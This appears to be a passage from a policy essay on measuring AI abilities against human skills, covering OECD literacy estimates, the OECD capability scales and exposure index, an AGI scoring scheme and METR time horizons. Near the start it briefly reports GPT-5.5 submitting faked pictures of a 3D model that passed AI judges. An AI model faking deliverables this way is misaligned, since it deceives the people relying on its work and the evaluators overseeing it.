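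When AI judges replaced the index's human judges, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself.

None of this is quite the evidence we would want for the OECD's 59%. Much of the index consists of work such as 3D modelling, video and architecture, and Epoch employs researchers and designers, whereas the typical worker in the OECD's calculation reads memos and instructions. AI may well be much better at that. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

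### From what AI can do to who loses work

The OECD said it had measured capability, not adoption, which also depends on cost, investment, regulation and whether people accept the technology. Its 2024 chapter gives later evidence on adoption, from job advertisements in ten countries up to 2021–22. Workplaces that had most likely adopted AI did not hire fewer people overall, but they advertised less than their competitors for budgeting and accounting, record keeping, and the use of spreadsheets and word processors. Those are everyday uses of literacy and numeracy, so this result gives the OECD's concern some support. The advertisements predate nearly all use of ChatGPT.

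In a newer working paper, summarised in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more useful. These measures are not test scores, but the finding raises the possibility that AI is weakening the link between skill and employment in people too. Estimates of what literacy is worth to a worker may then be out of date, even though they rest on far better data than we have for machines.

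Freelance demand did not fall everywhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but economists would expect something like it. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and firms then need more people for the parts AI can't do. Those parts also change. Epoch AI gives its own podcast as an example. If Claude learned to write better questions than the staff, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups.

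It is hardest to say which workers would lose. In its 2023 report, the OECD expected the greatest harm to workers with low literacy and numeracy, because AI had overtaken them in those skills. But in the early experiments the OECD reviewed a year later, AI helped the less experienced and less productive workers most, among programmers, customer support agents and office workers doing writing tasks. A weak reader with a good AI system may be able to do work that used to require a strong reader. Whether that worker is better off depends on how many others can now do the same work and on what employers pay for it.

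### The OECD's case for the calculation

Besides noting the gap between capability and adoption, the OECD cautioned that it had covered only two of the many skills that jobs require, and that an AI at an adult's level might not handle everyday reading and arithmetic as flexibly as that adult. It still said it was "safe to conclude" that AI's progress would have important effects on employment, particularly for workers with weak skills.

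Its argument holds even if the 59% is wrong by a wide margin, and it gives governments good reason to pay attention. Most workers read every day, adults' skills have barely changed in decades, and AI's skills are improving fast. Even in Finland, which had the highest share, only 25% of workers were at Level 4 or 5 in literacy, so no country could hope to educate most of its workforce past an AI at Level 3. The OECD already suspected in 2023 that trying to do so would soon be pointless, and that schools might do better to teach people to work with AI.

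The claim about weak readers needs a different argument, which the OECD supplied in 2024. If AI displaces translators and financial analysts and creates few new jobs for them, they will look for other work, and their literacy and numeracy will give them an advantage over less skilled applicants. The weakest readers could then lose out even if AI never did any of their work.

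## Scales of human ability built to rate AI

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, published on 3 June 2025, covers a much broader range of skills than a literacy score. Its nine written scales describe, level by level, what AI would have to do to match people at using language, dealing with others, handling objects and other skills. PISA and PIAAC play only a small part in it. The OECD mentions that researchers have occasionally given such tests to AI, but it now sees them mainly as inspiration for new tests designed for AI.

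The OECD also chose to start from a short list of basic abilities rather than from work tasks, as many economists do. A modern economy has tens of thousands of tasks, and most need several abilities at once, so a list of the ones AI can do would not show a minister clearly what has changed. A short list of abilities is easier to follow. Human abilities also change slowly, which should keep the scales stable as AI moves along them. PIAAC's scale is stable too, but it can't measure further progress once a model answers nearly everything correctly, whereas a written level can describe something no system has done yet.

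### Nine abilities and five levels

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. Arthur Graesser helped write the language scale and Ken Forbus the problem-solving scale. Both had rated questions from PIAAC, the scales' predecessor, in 2016 and 2021. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed the drafts, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale in their own field. The project also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

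Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search. A system at Level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are meant to differ in kind. On the manipulation scale, a robot at Level 2 puts toy blocks in a container, one at Level 3 sets a table, and one at Level 4 unloads a dishwasher.

AI is rated at the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably, so one impressive demonstration isn't enough. For example, the experts knew of a few vision systems with some Level 4 capabilities, but kept the rating at 3 because none was reliable enough. The methodology chapter requires AI to have all aspects of a level, but the OECD's overview of the ratings requires only most of them. In 2024, language models had most of what Level 3 of the language scale describes, but they reasoned poorly, stated falsehoods with confidence (hallucination)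 and could not learn from use. The experts gave them a 3, though they would probably have got a 2 under the stricter rule.

The table lists the ratings the experts set in November 2024, the kind of system each rating is based on, and part of what Level 5 requires.

| Ability | Rating | Systems behind the rating | Part of what Level 5 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Learning any language on the fly from a small dataset |
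| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's social robot AIBO | Fitting seamlessly into any social environment |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning software that follows logical rules | Solving messy problems that span several professions |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Work on a par with world-class creators |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Deciding when to delegate or abandon a long task |
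| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Combining every kind of memory and learning in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised systems, such as those in self-driving cars | Handling all the variation that a person might encounter |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | The speed and dexterity of a skilled person in any setting |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Refining vague instructions and making ethical decisions |

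(Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, including knowing what one doesn't know.)

No single system earned all nine ratings. The OECD team rated language models at Level 1 in problem solving, below the rule-following planners, because the models hallucinated and failed easily on unfamiliar problems. In creativity, language models were typically at Level 2, below AlphaZero. The ratings describe the best the whole field could do in each area, much as the PIAAC experts rated what a team might build.

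Every rating is a 2 or a 3, and the OECD admits that this follows from how the scales were built. The lower levels describe what AI had already achieved, and the upper levels describe what remained. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability, and there is no basis for comparing the step from 3 to 4 in language with the same step in vision.

### The language scale, level by level

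Six things are supposed to improve together as a system moves up the language scale: its grasp of meaning, the forms of language it handles (such as text and speech), the number of languages it covers, its access to knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to learn. The OECD describes the levels as follows.

A Level 1 system matches keywords, typically to search the web. It works with text in a single language, follows rules that people wrote, and has no knowledge of the world.

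A Level 2 system produces grammatical sentences and can solve some basic problems with knowledge from one body of text. It handles two forms of language, but only in the languages with the most available material. Its developers have to retrain it to improve it. A typical task is working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The experts put Siri, Apple's voice assistant, at this level.

A Level 3 system must reliably interpret and produce correct meanings, using several bodies of text and some logic and social reasoning. It processes most forms of language, supports a variety of languages even with only modest training data, and improves through further training. Its typical tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories.

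At Level 4, the system also interprets context properly and draws on knowledge from the whole web to analyse complex subjects. It handles all forms of language and very diverse languages, including some with little written material. It learns continuously enough that its developers can release major new versions without redesigning it. Dialogue is a typical task at this level.

A Level 5 system captures style, tone and humour, and it follows world events in real time and analyses them critically. It can learn any language from a small dataset and keeps learning continuously, without separate periods of retraining. The OECD's examples are automatic video description and structured reasoning that combines live information from several sources.

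These six things don't have to improve together, and in practice they haven't. ChatGPT was built for dialogue, a Level 4 task, but the experts put the model behind it at the bottom of Level 3 because of its limited reasoning and learning. People's abilities are uneven too. An adult who speaks only English may be excellent at humour and tone, which belong to Level 5, but covers no more languages than a Level 1 system. Parts of the description also concern how developers maintain a system, which a user might never notice.

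Nobody has tested a sample of adults on this scale, so it can't show how many people AI matches, whereas PIAAC can at least be used to estimate that. Policymakers should take particular care with the level numbers, because Level 3 in PIAAC literacy and Level 3 on the language scale share only the label. In its 2023 report, the OECD put AI at Level 3 in literacy and counted 90% of adults at or below that level. In 2025 it put AI at Level 3 on the language scale, but judged AI at that level to be well behind people.

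### What the levels rest on

The OECD wanted to base every level on a formal test with results for both AI and people. Few such tests exist, so the experts used benchmarks where they could, then competitions and studies of individual systems, and their own judgement for the rest.

Vision has some of the best evidence. One exercise rated 120 applications sampled from a database of more than 600. Half were at Level 2, many were at Levels 1 and 3, three were at Level 4 and none was at Level 5. A second exercise rated 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and GPT-4o's answers. The two exercises gave similar results, although GPT-4o's answers seem to be weak evidence of how good AI is.

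Language has thousands of tests, and the authors reviewed about half of the field's roughly 40 types of task. A test's place on the scale can shift when researchers make it harder. Other areas have far fewer tests. For manipulation, the author found 11 benchmark tasks for the lower levels and none that covered Levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark. For knowledge, learning and memory, the author rated systems by analysing what kinds of information their design allowed them to store and learn, instead of measuring their performance.

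The upper half of most scales therefore describes performance that nobody has measured. The PIAAC experts could see the questions and still split almost evenly on numeracy. It is harder to agree on whether a system shows "deep emotional understanding", a phrase from Level 5 of the social interaction scale. A single rating for each ability also hides any disagreement.

The OECD's scales are not always consistent about which abilities are difficult. Hallucination is solved only at Level 5 on the knowledge scale, and critical thinking doesn't appear until Level 5 on the language scale. But on the metacognition scale, a system must already evaluate its own knowledge critically at Level 3. The OECD noticed this and says it may need to harmonise the scales.

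### The updates planned for 2026

The ratings were already becoming outdated when the OECD published them. They cover an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which the experts still found too brittle for Level 3 in problem solving. The OECD planned to publish a first update at the beginning of 2026. It also planned to recruit a panel of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, to survey every month from 2026, and to analyse research plans for signs of coming breakthroughs. A workshop in 2026 would discuss which levels most needed new tests, and work on the tests would start in 2027.

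In the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on a European Commission forum, the team again named keeping the indicators up to date as one of its two priorities for 2026. The other was linking them to job tasks and skills. For that priority, the team has published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, which was the newest publication listed on the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, in June 2026. The page showed no updated ratings, no survey results and no workshop report. The panel and the workshop may have gone ahead without an announcement, but there is no public sign that the ratings have changed since November 2024.

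These ratings can become outdated in two years. Level 3 in problem solving includes solving mathematical and scientific problems in everyday language, like the word problems in school exams. Given the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026, a rating of 2 almost certainly understates its ability in that part of the scale. But level 3 also includes social and ethical reasoning, and mathematical proofs are not evidence of progress there. A new rating would require reassessing each part of the description.

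### Level 5 everywhere as a mark of general intelligence

Technology companies increasingly talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the OECD describes as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. The OECD argues that existing definitions are hard to apply. Google DeepMind, for instance, defined superhuman AGI as a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" at all tasks, which nobody could check. The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine of its scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI. A minister who hears that AGI has arrived could then ask what level the system has reached in each ability.

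That would be an improvement on arguing about a slogan, but the ratings would have to change first. They describe the state of the art across the field, so nine different systems could each reach Level 5 on one scale and together satisfy the benchmark. A collection of specialized systems, such as a chess program, a translation system and a robot arm, is not a general intelligence. The benchmark therefore makes sense only if a single system has to reach Level 5 on every scale. By that rule, the AI of 2024 was further from meeting the benchmark than the published ratings suggest.

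The human standard also differs between scales, as the OECD acknowledges. Level 4 in creativity corresponds to the general population and Level 5 to world-class creators. In manipulation, Level 5 corresponds to a skilled person. In social interaction, it includes an "unlimited" social memory, which nobody has. No person would reach Level 5 on all nine scales, so a system that did would be far above any individual, although the OECD calls the benchmark "human-level". AI could do most office work better than most office workers while remaining far below that benchmark, so a government that waited for Level 5 before preparing for large effects on employment would start too late.

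Another difficulty is that the OECD's description of AGI covers cognitive and social abilities, while the scales for manipulation and robotic intelligence also require a capable body. A model that surpassed every scientist but could not help a patient get dressed (a Level 5 manipulation task) would fail to qualify as AGI on these scales. Whether it should fail depends partly on how AGI is defined. Lacking a body might matter little for the risks that most worry people about AGI, and for much of its economic value.

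No one could currently confirm that a system had reached the benchmark, because the tests for the top levels don't exist. Experts would have to decide, probably under pressure from companies with a large financial interest in the answer. The nine ratings also wouldn't be independent evidence, because the scales overlap. The social interaction scale draws on language and problem solving, Level 5 in problem solving requires a deep understanding of emotions, and robotic intelligence combines nearly everything else. A single improvement or persistent weakness in social reasoning could therefore affect four ratings.

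The benchmark works better for refuting claims than for confirming them. One scale on which AI plainly falls short is enough to refute the claim that it matches people at everything, and a large gap is visible without a precise test. When the gaps become small, the wording of the levels will be too imprecise to settle whether AI matches people.

### From capability levels to occupations

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, May 2026) applies the scales to jobs. For each occupation, it compares the level of each ability the work requires with the level AI has reached, and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap index". A low value means AI is close to having everything the occupation needs. The index clearly improves on the OECD's 59% estimate from 2023 because it covers nine abilities and is based on what the work demands instead of how well the worker reads.

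The OECD had sketched the method a year earlier, with teachers as the example. It took one task from O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations: adapting teaching methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests. The OECD tentatively judged that this needs Level 5 in language, Level 4 in problem solving and Level 5 in social interaction. The simplest way to calculate a gap from such figures is to subtract AI's level from the required level on each scale, count zero where AI already has enough, and add up the results:

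gap = Σ max(0, required level − AI's level)

Under the November 2024 ratings, the teaching task has a gap of 2 in language, 2 in problem solving and 3 in social interaction, for a total of 7. A language model working alone would have a gap of 8, because its level in problem solving was only 1. The total would fall from 7 to 4 if the experts lowered each requirement by one level, or if AI advanced one level on each scale. A tentative judgement about what teachers need can therefore change the result as much as a major advance in the technology.

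According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, educational occupations as a group have a published index of 5.8, less than the 7 that three scales alone produce in the example. This may be partly because the group includes less demanding jobs, such as teaching assistants, and because a single task can require more than the occupation as a whole. The early judgements may also have been too high.

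| Occupational group | AI Capability Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

AI already has roughly the ability levels that billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry workers need, so the gap for these jobs is at or near zero. The gap is among the largest for chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists and judges. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences.

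The results for clerks are plausible because they fit the OECD's earlier evidence from job advertisements. The figures for physical work are harder to interpret. Robots were at Level 2 in manipulation, and unloading a dishwasher is a Level 4 task. By the simple formula, a kitchen worker who does this has a gap of 2 in manipulation alone, which would account for most of the total gap of 2.5 for food preparation and serving. That one gap could stop a restaurant from replacing the worker at all, even though the total looks small. An office job with five gaps of half a level each would have the same total, but AI might already do much of it tolerably well. The separate gaps are therefore a better starting point than the total for planning retraining.

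Because the scales overlap, a weakness in social reasoning can count against AI twice, under social interaction and under problem solving. This makes jobs that rely on social reasoning, such as social work, look safer from automation than they would if the scales were independent.

The OECD intends the measure to help governments look five to ten years ahead. Unless it revised the ratings for the paper, "current AI" in the index means the AI of late 2024, and exposure in thinking jobs has probably grown since. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* stresses that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict job losses. Jeffrey Roach, an economist quoted in Wealth Professional, gives the example of American diagnostic imaging centres, which have been hiring because cheaper scans attracted more patients, although many people expected them to cut staff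 as AI took over analysis. Demand for bookkeeping, by contrast, has fallen.

### A definition based on human intelligence research

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried a different way to make general intelligence measurable. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This definition sets one human standard throughout and leaves out robotics.

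Hendrycks and colleagues chose what to measure using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The theory arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow ones at the bottom. The researchers selected ten broad abilities, broke each into narrower ones, and described tasks for testing them. Each broad ability is worth ten percentage points, and a system that scored 100% would match the well-educated adult.

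| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by about one point a month between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the gain came in mathematics, reasoning and the processing of sound and images, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, stayed at zero. These uneven gains make it unreliable to extend the overall trend, which would put AI at 100% in early 2029.

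That zero also shows how much the total depends on how it is calculated. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, so a complete inability to store new memories lowers a system's total by only ten points. If they had used the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), both models would have scored zero, because a single zero makes the product zero. Neither method is obviously right. An assistant that forgets every conversation is still useful for translating a letter, but it can't learn an office's routines as a new employee would. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

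They also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can appear to remember earlier conversations by rereading a record of them every time it answers. This takes more computation as the record grows, and the model may fail when the record becomes too long. A test that only checked whether the model recalled yesterday's instructions could miss this weakness.

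Results from Hou and colleagues suggest that machine abilities may not divide up the way human ones do. This is less of a problem for defining human-level AI than for predicting how a model will perform. Deciding whether AI can do everything a well-educated adult can requires a full list of what such adults can do, and a century of intelligence research is a reasonable source for that list. But a policymaker can't infer from a score of 7 out of 10 for reasoning how the model will do on reasoning tasks outside the tests.

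The profile of scores is more useful to a government than the total. It shows which human abilities anyone claiming AGI would still have to account for, and the tests behind it are specific enough for outsiders to challenge. It is little help in judging whether an AI can do a particular job, because nobody has established how many points a job such as accounting requires.

### Rating what each task demands

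Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating how much of an ability each question needs. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote the OECD's metacognition scale, which works on the same principle. Its levels describe how much metacognition a task needs, without mentioning AI or people.

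Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating how demanding a question is, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two concern how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. GPT-4o applied the instructions to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ratings.

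On PIAAC's scale, the mileage question has one difficulty score. On the general scales it would have 18 ratings, presumably low for arithmetic and knowledge and somewhat higher for finding the right entry in the logbook. If a model failed the question, these ratings would give a researcher some idea why.

To measure a model's ability on each scale, the researchers then plot its success rate against the level of demand and fit the same kind of curve as PIAAC's, with the demanded level in place of the question's difficulty. The model's θ is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model has a θ of 3 in logical reasoning and the curve's slope is 1.5, it should answer 82% of Level 2 questions and 18% of Level 4 questions correctly, as long as nothing else about the questions is harder for it than the reasoning.

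Researchers set a question's level using written instructions instead of adults' answers, so they can rate a question that no adult in a survey would answer correctly. This avoids PIAAC's ceiling. It also doesn't require assuming measurement invariance, because researchers aren't placing a machine on a curve estimated from people. However, θ doesn't directly show how a model compares with people. A minister could learn that a model reaches Level 3 in logical reasoning but not how many adults do, unless someone gave the same questions to a sample of adults.

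Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly. They trained a simple statistical program on the 18 ratings and 15 models' past results. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta, its predictions were right about 88% of the time. For comparison, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The program's predictions were also better than those from more opaque methods. A government would most need predictions for unfamiliar kinds of task, but the program was less accurate on those.

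The same ratings exposed faults in the benchmarks. Some tests named for one ability also required several others, and some had only questions of middling difficulty, so they could not show where weak models start to succeed or where strong ones start to fail. The OECD could check its own tests the same way, by having the 57 literacy questions from its expert study rated on all 18 scales to see how much reasoning, attention and background knowledge they require from a model.

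Of the approaches discussed here, this one comes closest to helping an agency that wants to use AI for a specific purpose. A benefits office could have a few hundred of its letters rated for the abilities they demand, then compare the ratings with a model's profile to identify which letters staff should keep handling. It would still need to test the model on real letters, because the benchmark questions all have answers that are easy to mark, and the quality of a reply to a distressed claimant usually isn't easy to judge.

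### Measuring AI by how long a task takes people

Another method measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), from the research group METR, used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed experienced professionals on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

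Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model on this measure in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have horizons well over 50 minutes.

An hour of work means the same thing to a minister and an engineer, unlike a Level 3 or a score of 57%. A time scale also has no upper limit, although extending it requires paying professionals to do longer tasks. But it puts every kind of difficulty on one scale. Copying a thousand addresses by hand and diagnosing an obscure software fault may both take a person four hours, yet one may be trivial for AI and the other impossible. Time works best within a single field where longer tasks are harder, such as software. It would be a poor guide to teaching or care work, where much of the job is paying attention to someone for as long as they need it.

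The 50% success rate used to define a model's time horizon matters as much as the horizon's length. In the METR study, the tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it could complete half the time, or some ten minutes for a model with a 50-minute horizon. If the same curve held at higher success rates, that model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 15 seconds.
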